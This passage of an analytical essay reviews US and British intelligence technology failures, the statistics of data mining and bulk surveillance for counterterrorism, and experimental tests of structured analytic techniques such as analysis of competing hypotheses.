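The 2001 contract was part of Trilogy, a programme to replace the FBI's computers, its network and its main investigative software. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) describes what went wrong. The FBI had first planned only to put a web page in front of its old case system. After the attacks it ordered a new system, the Virtual Case File, to replace paper files and let staff throughout the bureau read criminal and terrorism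 cases. Congress added $78 million to speed up Trilogy.

The contractor, SAIC, delivered the software by the accelerated deadline of December 2003, but the FBI rejected it because it did not work as a system. A year later the project had shrunk to a prototype for two offices, where staff could approve documents electronically and then load them into the old system. An FBI official said one-tenth of the planned capability had been completed, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The FBI ended the project in March 2005, after spending more than three years and about $170 million on it.

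The inspector general blamed poor management, including vague and changing requirements, weak contracts, poor oversight and unrealistic schedules. Some of the changes in requirements were hard to avoid, because the bureau was turning from solving crimes to preventing attacks while SAIC was writing the software. The new computers and network, which were easier to specify, arrived by April 2004. The FBI kept the idea of one search across many databases and eventually built it after the Fort Hood shooting.

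### Trailblazer and ThinThread

The NSA began Trailblazer in fiscal year 2000 to cope with the growth of internet and mobile communications. It planned to build the system largely from commercial technology and to have a first version in use by 2009. The agency chose Trailblazer over ThinThread, a cheaper system that a small group of its own engineers, including William Binney and Edward Loomis, had built. They designed ThinThread to select useful traffic at the point of collection and to encrypt the identities of Americans.

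The Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) reports an audit prompted by a complaint to a Pentagon hotline. The complaint alleged that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer and disregarded solutions to urgent security needs. Government censors blacked out most of the findings before releasing the audit, so the public cannot see which allegations the auditors upheld. The NSA rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Its director replied that leading cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. In 2005 he told Congress that Trailblazer was years late and several hundred million dollars over budget. The NSA abandoned the program in 2006.

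Binney and Loomis (2014) argued in *NSA Insiders Reveal What Went Wrong*, a memo they wrote with other former colleagues, that the agency was overwhelmed by useless data and could no longer monitor terrorists effectively. They cited an internal briefing in which the NSA acknowledged that it was collecting data faster than it could process and store it. However, Binney and Loomis were defending ThinThread, their own rejected design, and no public test shows how it would have performed at full scale. Trailblazer's delays and cost suggest poor management, but the evidence does not show which design was better.

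### The Army and Palantir

The Army's Distributed Common Ground System, or DCGS-A, combined informants' reports, intercepts and satellite images to help soldiers understand and predict an enemy's actions. In January 2012 the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, judged it mature enough for production, based on a laboratory test. After soldiers used it under realistic field conditions in May and June, the office rated it "not effective, not suitable, and not survivable", according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System*. In Pentagon testing, these terms mean that a unit could not do its job with the system, that the system was not reliable or usable enough, and that it could not withstand attack, in this case by hackers.

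The Washington Times (2013) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had described practical problems with the software. Work broke down when it had to pass between networks with different levels of secrecy, and workstations failed. Soldiers needed 80 hours of basic training and still found the software hard to use. The Army removed the part that handled top-secret material and issued the rest. By January 2016 DOT&E had rated a later release effective and suitable, though still open to cyberattack because the Army's network was vulnerable. The unit in that test had trained on the system in three earlier events.

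DCGS-A suited analysts' work poorly, and training was part of the solution. Many units in Afghanistan preferred commercial software from Palantir, a California company, and used it to track roadside bombs. The Army's test command surveyed Palantir's users there in 2012. According to The Washington Times (2012), the Army ordered the resulting assessment destroyed and replaced it with one less favourable to Palantir. Critics also accused the Army of keeping the software from units that asked for it. Inside Defense reported that the Army denied this and said it was looking at how to bring Palantir into its own system. Colonel Dave Pendall, a former division intelligence officer who had used DCGS-A for daily reports in eastern Afghanistan, told The Washington Times that it had met his requirements.

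Palantir sued the Army in 2016, won, and later became the main contractor for DCGS-A. In its 2022 assessment, DOT&E objected that the planned surveys, interviews and screenshots could not establish whether DCGS-A's picture of the battlefield was accurate or complete. A year later DOT&E reported that the Army had operationally tested only the new version's cybersecurity, and that the Army's test plan had no method for checking whether the system's analytical products matched the data it had imported. Soldiers' preference for Palantir is good evidence that it was easier to use but weak evidence that they reached better conclusions with it, because users can be satisfied with a tool that leaves something out, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were.

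### Following links

Software can look for terrorists in two ways. One, link analysis, starts from a person already under suspicion. The software first works out which records refer to the same person, despite different spellings or missing information. It then connects people who share details such as a telephone number, address or credit card, and the analyst follows these connections outward from the suspect.

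The hijackers of 11 September had left many such connections. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* lists some of them (Jonas and Harper, 2006; passage reprinted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2006). Mihdhar and Hazmi shared a home in San Diego, two other hijackers rented the same post box in Florida for a year, and another pair shared a flat in New Jersey. Several shared credit card numbers, frequent-flyer numbers or contact telephone numbers when they booked flights. Anyone who had started with Mihdhar and Hazmi in late August 2001 could in principle have found some of the others.

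Jonas, an IBM scientist, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, concluded from this that agencies needed to be able to find and combine what the government already held about specific suspects. The case of Mihdhar and Hazmi supports this conclusion. The method still depends on a good starting point, and it becomes less selective with each step away from the suspect. If each person has 50 contacts and none of them overlap, one step reaches 50 people, two steps reach 2,500, and three steps reach 125,000. Most of these people will have no connection with terrorism.

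### Predicting suspects, and the base rate

Predictive data mining scores everyone in a database by how well they fit a pattern, so it does not require a named suspect. The software learns the pattern from past cases, or an analyst supplies it. Banks use this method to find stolen credit cards. The Pentagon hoped to do something similar with Total Information Awareness, a research programme it launched in early 2002 to analyse very large amounts of personal data. Congress cut off most of the programme's funding in 2003 after a public outcry.

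The main statistical objection is that terrorists are extremely rare, so only a small share of the people a test flags would be terrorists. Suppose a database covers 10 million people, of whom 100 are terrorists. A test flags 99 percent of the terrorists and clears 99 percent of everyone else, which is far better than any real test of this kind is likely to do.

- The test flags 99 of the 100 terrorists.
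- It also flags 1 percent of the 9,999,900 innocent people, or 99,999 of them.
- Of the 100,098 people flagged, 99 are terrorists, or about one in 1,011.

If clearing one person takes an investigator a day, the list would occupy about 455 investigators for a year. Half the people on the list would be terrorists only if the test wrongly flagged about one innocent person in 100,000, a thousand times fewer than it does.

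Jonas and Harper added that nobody could build such a test. A bank has many thousands of confirmed frauds to learn from, and a mistake requires little more than a telephone call to the customer. Major terrorist attacks are few, and each differs from the last, so they give software no reliable pattern to learn. Jonas and Harper concluded that data mining is "not well suited to the terrorist discovery problem". The security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted this passage in *CATO Report on Data Mining and Terrorism* (Schneier, 2006). Stanford CIS (2006), the blog of a law school centre, went further and argued that the public would lose privacy without gaining any security.

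The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar conclusion in 2008. Its committee included a former defence secretary, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Seattle's police chief. Smart Data Collective quotes the committee as finding that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Reason (2009) explained that the committee objected to scanning the general population for suspicious patterns, not to data mining aimed at particular suspects.

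Others thought the critics had gone too far. Taipale (2007), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that engineers and lawmakers could design them to protect privacy. The writer at Smart Data Collective noted that every technique produces false positives and argued that data mining should be judged against the alternatives.

This reply has some merit, because an agency can test the flagged people again. If the second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it cuts the 99,999 false alarms to about 1,000 and still flags 98 of the terrorists. About one in eleven of the people still flagged is then a terrorist. But a second test that uses the same travel and telephone records will tend to make the same mistakes, and would then remove far fewer false alarms.

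Starting with a smaller group helps more. Suppose link analysis from known suspects produces a list of 10,000 people that includes 50 of the 100 terrorists. The original test then flags about 50 terrorists and 100 innocent people, so about one in three people flagged is a terrorist. But nobody examines the other 50 terrorists, who have no visible link to a known suspect. Narrowing the search raises the base rate, and therefore precision, but limits recall.

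### More than analysts could read

Bulk collection means gathering large amounts of data, much of it about people who are not suspects. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents about the practice, including complaints by intelligence agencies' own staff.

Analysts at the NSA published columns on its internal network, and The Intercept (2015) collected about a dozen such documents, written between 2006 and 2012. One analyst warned in 2011 of "analysis paralysis". Another told a story about two men who buy melons for a dollar each, sell them for a dollar each, and wonder whether they need a bigger truck. This analyst had tried to find out which telephone data mattered most, in case storage ran short, but had no way to measure it. The office joke was that the only way to learn whether a source mattered was to shut it off and see if someone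 screamed. Some of the other documents were more hopeful and described new tools, so the collection shows that some staff were worried, but not how many.

According to a training slideshow from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but an analyst with three hundred leads, ten of them interesting, is probably no better off. An analyst with time to check only three leads a day, picked at random, would find the interesting one in the first case. In the second, the analyst would find an interesting lead only about one day in ten, even though there are ten times as many.

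The most quoted figure comes from a British programme called PRESTON. The Intercept (2016) reported that the programme had intercepted more than five million communications in six months and that 97 percent were "not viewed". The slides, published as The Intercept's *Preston Study* (2016), confirm that staff viewed only 3 percent of the material from November 2008 to April 2009. According to the slides, the count left out viewing in several databases, including XKeyscore, a major search tool, so the true share was higher by an unknown amount. The slides also show that PRESTON intercepted the communications of people named in warrants rather than collecting in bulk, which is why the low figure worried GCHQ.

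PRESTON also supplied most of the useful reporting on the G20 summit in London in April 2009, according to the same slides. A person's internet connection generates a great deal of useless traffic, so an unread share of 97 percent does not mean that staff missed 97 percent of the intelligence. The slides give no estimate of what staff had missed, because they mention no sample of the unviewed items.

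MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described the danger more explicitly in a draft report of February 2010. It warned ministers' departments that it could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully", which created a real risk of missing life-saving intelligence it already held. *Digint Imbalance*, another document, which The Intercept published in 2016, explains how this happened. Except in the most urgent cases, investigators received raw, unfiltered internet data. They often left it partly unread because they got more, with less effort, from summaries of telephone calls that other staff had prepared. This was a sensible use of their time, but like the NSA's reporting threshold before 2001, it determined in advance which material nobody would see.

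MI5 said that it had dealt with part of the problem. Gallagher (2012), in *Surveillance, Britain's Secret Agencies, and Drowning in Data*, cited that year's report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. The head of MI5 had told the committee that over half the material MI5 caught had not been processed, and that a programme to fix this was now complete.

The Intercept asked whether data overload had contributed to the murder of Lee Rigby, a British soldier killed in London in 2013 by two men known to MI5. One of them had said in an online exchange that he wanted to murder a soldier. Parliament's committee found in 2014 that the exchange took place on an American company's service and that the agencies learned of it only after the attack, so reading the data they already held faster would not have revealed it.

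### The telephone records

Senior NSA officials defended bulk collection on the grounds that "you need the haystack to find the needle," as the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said in 2013. The clearest test of that claim was the NSA's collection of telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of most Americans' calls, but not what people said. Analysts could start from a number they had reason to link to terrorism and follow its contacts up to three steps out.

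The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan federal agency with access to classified files, concluded in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) that the programme had shown only limited value. The board could not identify "a single instance" in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It also knew of no case in which they had directly helped to uncover a previously unknown plot. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

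The board also considered the argument that such records would have located Mihdhar in San Diego through his calls to the facility the NSA was watching. It attributed the failure to find him mainly to agencies not sharing the information they had. The government already had a suspect number and could have requested the records of calls to it without collecting everyone else's.

ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reported that three of the board's five members supported its main conclusions and two dissented. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the programme should not be judged only by the plots it uncovered. Officials could also use the records to check quickly whether a foreign plot had an American connection, and a negative answer let them spend their time elsewhere. This benefit was real but hard to count. According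 to PBS (2014), a senior NSA executive led a group of internal dissenters who warned in 2009 that the records produced too little intelligence to justify the backlash if the public found out. The agency's leaders took the warning seriously but kept collecting the records. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's central store of the records and left them with the telephone companies.

### The case for bulk data

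British reviewers reached a more favourable conclusion about their own agencies. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) examined four powers in a bill then before Parliament: bulk interception of communications, bulk acquisition of records about communications, bulk hacking of equipment, and the keeping of large sets of personal data. David Anderson, the lawyer who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws, and a security-cleared team studied about 60 cases and questioned some 85 intelligence officials, asking whether other methods could have produced the same results. They found a proven operational case for three of the powers. The case for bulk hacking was distinct but not yet proven, since GCHQ had done this only under targeted warrants.

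Two of the cases, as Professional Security described them, show how bulk data can help. GCHQ used bulk interception to find malicious software that an overseas crime gang had placed on a nationally important British network, and police made arrests. In 2016 GCHQ used the same kind of data to link a destructive attack on a European media company to other attacks. Hacking tools leave technical traces that recur from one victim to the next, so an analyst who finds a trace in one attack can search for it in others. The main weakness of trying to predict terrorists is that no such repeated pattern exists.

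The Home Office had also told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that every major MI5 investigation in the previous decade had relied on communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom and when, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2011–2012*. This claim supports requests to telephone companies about particular people, but it is little evidence of the value of collecting everyone's records in advance.

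The American and British findings conflict less than they seem to. The privacy board considered one set of telephone records and one purpose, stopping terrorism, while Anderson considered several kinds of data and also counted uses against foreign spies, hackers and child abusers. The agencies also used their data differently. MI5 made 20,042 applications to consult its bulk telephone data in 2015, while the NSA searched from fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012.

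Both reviews depended on examples from agencies that wanted to keep their powers. The privacy board's finding is more striking because the NSA had a strong incentive to present its best cases. Anderson accepted that a few successes cannot establish a power's overall value, and he looked for a range of cases and tested them against the alternatives. His review still could not show how often bulk data misled investigators, or how many threats they overlooked in data they already had. The government had also told him not to consider whether the powers were proportionate, which was for Parliament to decide.

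### A controlled test of Jigsaw

These reviews assessed whole programmes, and none compared analysts who had a tool with analysts who did not. University researchers ran such comparisons on a much smaller scale. Visual analytics software presents a collection of documents as timelines, networks and other pictures that the user can rearrange. Designers had often asked trained analysts to try this software, but had seldom tested the systems against plainer methods.

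Kang, Görg and Stasko tested Jigsaw, a system from Stasko's own laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Jigsaw picks out the people, places and organisations in a set of reports and shows which of them appear together. Sixteen students each had 90 minutes to find a terrorist plot hidden in 50 short invented reports. Four worked on paper, four used ordinary desktop files and search, four used a simple reader that highlighted names and allowed searches, and four used the full Jigsaw system. The researchers scored each student's account of the plot out of 100.

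| Method | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50 | 23 | 87 |
| Desktop files and search | 50 | 29 | 67 |
| Reader with highlighted names | 44 | 15 | 81 |
| Jigsaw | 80 | 58 | 95 |

The Jigsaw group did much better on average, but the best student with paper beat two of the four Jigsaw users. If the tool had made no difference, four students picked at random from the sixteen would have ranked this high as a group about one time in 48. That is encouraging for a study of this size, though Jigsaw's designers ran it and the participants were not working analysts.

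The experiment also did not reproduce data overload. The eight students who used paper or desktop files got through all 50 reports but averaged only 50 points, so their difficulty was in putting the reports together. Jigsaw seems to have helped with that. One Jigsaw user opened only 23 reports, following connections from one person to the next, and scored 90. Another opened 31 and scored 95. A student with the simple reader also opened 31, chosen by keyword search, and had the lowest score, 15.

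## Structured analytic techniques and how they fared in experiments

Intelligence agencies tried to make it easier to put reports together by training analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. The techniques needed little software.

### From optional advice to official method

Heuer worked out much of the thinking behind these techniques decades before agencies adopted them widely. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) republished articles he had written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the techniques stayed largely optional until the failures over the attacks of September 2001 and the estimate of Iraq's weapons.

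In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had started from a shared presumption that Iraq had such weapons and read ambiguous evidence as confirming it. Their managers had also neglected established ways of challenging a consensus, such as devil's advocacy.

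Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The act told the new director of national intelligence to ensure that agencies carried out "alternative analysis" as appropriate, which is looser than the mandate for structured techniques that Mandel and colleagues describe. In 2007 the director's office issued standards that required analysts, among other things, to distinguish their assumptions from their judgments. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) set out the techniques that the agency taught in its foundation courses, and the government published the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* in 2009.

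In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their assumptions, then ask what supports each one and what would follow if it were wrong. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for RAND, describe a CIA paper that did this for four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment and also examined whether each had once been right but no longer was.

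In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best possible case against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe it. An indicator list names observable events that would signal a particular development, such as a coup or an invasion, and analysts review it periodically to see how many have occurred.

### Will Iraq retaliate?

The best-known technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). He designed it to counter confirmation bias, because evidence that fits an analyst's favourite explanation may fit others just as well.

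*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter in which Heuer sets out the method, illustrates it with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Heuer made up the evidence for the example.

1. **List the hypotheses.** A group of analysts with different backgrounds proposes every reasonable answer. They drop a hypothesis only if there is evidence against it, because a lack of evidence for it proves little. A well-planned deception, for instance, should leave few traces. Heuer's example has three hypotheses: Iraq will not retaliate, it will sponsor some minor terrorist actions, or it is planning a major attack.
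2. **List the evidence.** This includes the analysts' own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but have not seen.
3. **Fill in a matrix.** The analyst takes one item at a time and marks whether it is consistent (+) or inconsistent (−) with each hypothesis, with a double minus for a strong conflict.

| Evidence | No retaliation | Minor terrorist actions | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
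| Saddam Hussein says publicly that he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| Iraq launched no terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War | + | + | − |
| Assumption: Iraq does not want to provoke the United States again | + | + | − |
| Iraq broadcasts to its agents by radio more often or for longer | − | + | + |
| Iraq tells its embassies to tighten security | − | + | + |
| Assumption: failing to retaliate would be an unacceptable loss of face | −− | + | + |
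| **Marks against** | **4** | **0** | **2** |

4. **Refine the matrix.** The analyst rewords hypotheses where necessary and deletes evidence that does not help to choose between them. Saddam's statement goes, because he might say the same thing whatever he intended. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which tells a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.
5. **Try to reject hypotheses.** The analyst now reads down the columns and looks at the minuses. Minor terrorist actions come out as the most likely, with nothing against them. Heuer calls this a rough ranking and insists that the analyst, "not the matrix, must make the decision".
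6. **Test the result.** The analyst rechecks the few items that matter most and asks what would happen if they were wrong.
7. **Report on every hypothesis,** including the unlikely ones.
8. **Name future events** that would show that the situation is developing differently.

Step 6 shows that the ranking of "no retaliation" against a major attack depends on guesses about Saddam's pride and on how to read the embassies' security order. If the assumption about loss of face is wrong, the marks against "no retaliation" fall from four to two, level with a major attack. If the embassies were also only taking the precautions any government would take after being bombed, the marks fall to one. Minor terrorist actions still lead in every case, but partly because the hypothesis is so vague. "Some minor actions" is compatible with caution, anger, threats and silence, so little evidence conflicts with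 it, and the method counts only conflicts.

### Counting conflicts and weighing evidence

Heuer suggested an optional refinement in which probabilities replace the plus and minus signs. For each cell, the analyst would estimate how likely the item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, multiplies these numbers together for each hypothesis and then multiplies the result by the hypothesis's base rate.

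ACH's count can favor the opposite conclusion. Suppose an army is gathering near a border, either to attack or to hold an exercise, and analysts have five independent items of evidence. The percentages are invented.

| Item | Chance if an attack is coming | Chance if it is an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The army calls up reserves | 90% | 50% |
| It moves ammunition forward | 90% | 50% |
| It opens field hospitals | 90% | 50% |
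| It cancels leave | 90% | 50% |
| The commanding general goes abroad for a week | 10% | 30% |

An analyst using ACH would mark the general's trip as strongly inconsistent with an attack, for two points, and inconsistent with an exercise, for one. The other four items conflict with neither hypothesis, so they add no points. The analyst would favor an exercise because it has the lower inconsistency score.

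The probability of seeing all five items is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, if an attack is coming, and 0.5⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.019, if it is an exercise. If attacks and exercises are equally common, Bayes' rule puts the chance of an attack at about 78 percent. Four items that each favour an attack almost two to one outweigh one that favours an exercise three to one, but ACH does not count them. If only one such build-up in ten leads to an attack, the chance falls to about 28 percent and an exercise is more likely. ACH then gives the right answer, but only by luck, because its count leaves out the base rate.

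Heuer wanted analysts to concentrate on evidence that conflicts with a hypothesis, because a single item can be enough to reject a hypothesis, while no amount of agreement proves one. Mandel and colleagues think this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. One black swan disproves the general claim that all swans are white, but intelligence analysts ask about particular events, such as whether a country is building a bomb, and a single report seldom settles such a question.

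They also show how much depends on the marking. Three analysts agree that five items conflict mildly with one hypothesis, and that three items conflict somewhat more strongly with its rival. All three give the five mild conflicts one point each. The analyst who readily gives double marks scores the rival at six and prefers the hypothesis with five mild conflicts. One who gives two double marks scores it at five, a tie. One who gives none scores it at three and prefers the rival. They agree about the evidence and still reach three different conclusions. (Mandel and colleagues print the first and last of these outcomes the wrong way round.)

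### Early trials

Heuer described ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but the controlled tests came after his book. Pirolli, Good and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, gave two cases to 25 students of intelligence at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Twelve used ACH with new software and 13 used it with paper and rulers. The two groups considered similar numbers of hypotheses and amounts of evidence, and both marked about a quarter of their matrix cells as conflicts. The software users reported a lower workload, 3.9 out of 7 compared with 5.1 for the paper users. The trial could not show whether ACH works, because no group worked without it and the researchers did not score the answers.

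In a companion test at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, six naval reservists solved one problem in their own way and a second with the software. They considered more hypotheses with the software and thought it would improve their reports. But everyone used it second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

The MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that works for the government, ran a more direct test on 24 people, who judged three explanations of a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They received 60 items of evidence in four batches and tended to rate new evidence as supporting the explanation they already preferred. ACH reduced this confirmation bias only among participants without intelligence experience. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with, according to *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami,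 Belton and Mandel, 2019). Another early study, at the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with working analysts and had little effect in the other.

### The captive from Zuma

The most informative experiment used fifty British analysts, who had worked in intelligence for fourteen months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take their organisation's half-day ACH course and then use the method. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, while Dhami and colleagues analysed their written working, so the two papers cover the same people and are not independent tests.

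Each analyst had to identify the tribe of a captive from the invented region of Zuma, which had four tribes. The Acanda made up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The analysts learned twelve facts about the captive and how common each was in every tribe. For example, he was under forty, as were 90 percent of the Conda and 10 percent of the Acanda. He had taken a truth serum, so the analysts didn't have to consider whether he was lying. If the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 percent probability that he was Conda, 31 percent that he was Dengo, 15 percent Bango and 8 percent Acanda.

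The problem is hard for ACH. If the size of the tribes is ignored, the twelve facts slightly favor the tiny Acanda over the Conda. Counting conflicts does no better. If a fact conflicts with a tribe when it is true of fewer than half its members, the Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five conflicts each, and the Dengo, who are actually the second most likely, come last with seven.

| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
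|---|---|---|
| Used all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most telling | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on an assumption | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | None |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
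| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts were more thorough, as the method intends, but no more accurate. The two groups identified the right tribe 36 and 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Most of the trained analysts ignored Heuer's central rule and added up the evidence for and against each hypothesis. Fourteen of the untrained analysts drew an ACH-style matrix without instruction.

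The analysts' probabilities show the same split between handling evidence and reaching conclusions. The trained group was much better at rating how useful each fact was (an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for the untrained group), but its probabilities missed the correct ones by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the untrained analysts and 33 for random numbers. With only fifty people, the gap between the groups could easily be chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a small benefit from ACH to a fairly large loss of accuracy.

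### Tests of the matrix itself

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that Britain taught its intelligence staff, and reported in 2019 that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues tried the method on 191 law students, who had to decide what further evidence to collect about a criminal suspect. Students with and without ACH training both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and they rated his guilt about equally. Only around a third of the trained students said they had used the ACH matrix.

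Researchers reported in 2024 on whether the layout of the matrix makes a difference. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in one of three forms: Heuer's matrix, with hypotheses across the top; a matrix turned on its side, with hypotheses down the side; or ordinary paragraphs. The researchers could tell from people's answers whether they had relied only on supporting evidence. Most people did so with Heuer's layout and with the paragraphs, but only a minority did with the sideways matrix. The sideways layout lets people read everything about one hypothesis along a row, which may be easier than comparing several hypotheses item by item. The finding comes from one short task, and most participants were young women at university, so it needs repeating with analysts.

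The same researchers then gave Heuer's layout to 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets without asking them to use ACH. Two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, about a fifth used only supporting evidence, and 15 percent used only contrary evidence, as Heuer's rule requires. When the reliability of the evidence changed, 98 percent of those who balanced it changed their answer as they should have, but only a third of the nine people who used contrary evidence alone did. Most participants did not show the confirmation bias that was used to justify ACH.

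### Random error and averaging

Bias is error in a consistent direction. Random error is the variation that arises when different people, or the same person on different days, judge the same evidence differently. Chang and colleagues argued in 2018 that the designers of structured techniques had focused on bias and paid too little attention to random error. The designers assumed that splitting a problem into small judgments makes the result more consistent, but nobody had tested this. The captive's case, with four tribes and twelve facts, requires 48 separate ratings, and analysts can be inconsistent in any of them. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently. Chang and colleagues also warned that a technique aimed at one bias, such as overconfidence, can push analysts into the opposite one.

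Averaging reduces random error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Mandel and colleagues averaged the fifty analysts' answers after correcting an obvious mistake in them. Each analyst's four probabilities should have totaled 100 percent, since the captive belonged to exactly one tribe, but the totals averaged 154 percent among the untrained analysts and 177 percent among the trained ones. The correction moves each set of answers to the nearest set that totals 100 percent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which total 120, become 15, 25, 35 and 25.

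| Answers | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As the analysts gave them | 23 |
| Corrected to add up to 100 percent | 15 |
| Corrected, then averaged over all fifty analysts | 9 |

The total reduction in error was 61 percent, and averaging groups of three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging. Some of the reduction did not depend on what the analysts knew. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25 percent for every tribe would have been wrong by about 13 points, less than the corrected individual answers were. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error, because it pulled them towards 25 percent. But only the real analysts' ranking of the tribes improved as the groups grew. Their final error of 9 points was also smaller than the error from answering 25 percent every time, so they knew something that their individual answers had obscured.

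Some evidence also comes from real intelligence work. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and that moving the stated probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent removed much of this excess caution. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 on a classified prediction market in which American analysts gave probabilities and could see the group's combined estimate. Its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis of the same questions. Such methods need several people to answer the same question with a number, and agencies seldom organise their work that way. Averaging also cannot remove an error that everyone shares, just as a second reader with the same expectations adds little protection.

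### The case for the techniques

Supporters of the techniques have never defended them on accuracy alone. A matrix also leaves a record that a colleague can examine cell by cell, and two analysts who disagree can use it to find the item they disagree on. With an unaided expert, colleagues have only a conclusion and a reputation to go on. This benefit is real, but the record does not always show how an analyst decided. In the Zuma experiment, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that their own matrix did not support.

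The techniques may also widen the range of futures that analysts consider. Artner and colleagues read 63 reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, and found explicit use of a structured technique in 18. Those reports generally discussed more possible outcomes, while the others tended to assume that present trends would continue. The difference may arise partly because analysts choose the techniques for subjects that already seem uncertain. The researchers considered their sample too small for firm conclusions, and it does not show which reports proved right. None of the 18 reports named ACH. Most used scenarios, and all dealt with the future, so the review provides little evidence about how well the techniques help analysts reconstruct past events.

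Brainstorming and devil's advocacy have better experimental support than ACH, according to reviewers who compared the three. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who write down ideas separately and then pool them produce more ideas than the same number of people talking in a group. Artner and colleagues are less favourable to devil's advocacy, citing studies in which it failed to make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes increased their confidence in the view being challenged. Betts had given a similar warning, listing devil's advocates among the remedies with drawbacks.

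Defenders of ACH have a stronger argument when they object that the experiments were unrealistic, since real analysts do not receive four complete hypotheses, exact percentages and a truthful prisoner. Mandel, Dhami and their colleagues accept this but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. Their answer is reasonable for scoring evidence but weaker for the first step of ACH, in which analysts think of explanations they might have overlooked. The Zuma task supplied every explanation, so it could not test that benefit, and the naval reservists did consider more hypotheses when they used the ACH software.

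Only five of the 25 trained analysts in the British experiment followed ACH's counting rule, so a defender could also argue that the experiment tested the method badly applied. But agencies that adopt ACH would probably see similar departures from Heuer's method. The analysts in the experiment had just taken the course and had instructions in front of them. Army intelligence officers in an earlier study also resisted the method after repeated instruction. Even Britain's Ministry of Defence taught a different procedure under the same name, in which analysts score how likely each item is under a hypothesis and add up the scores.

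Heuer also recommended ACH for groups, but few studies have properly tested this. In one study, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted, especially in groups whose members started with similar beliefs, but the study had no comparison group using another method, so it could not show whether ACH helped.

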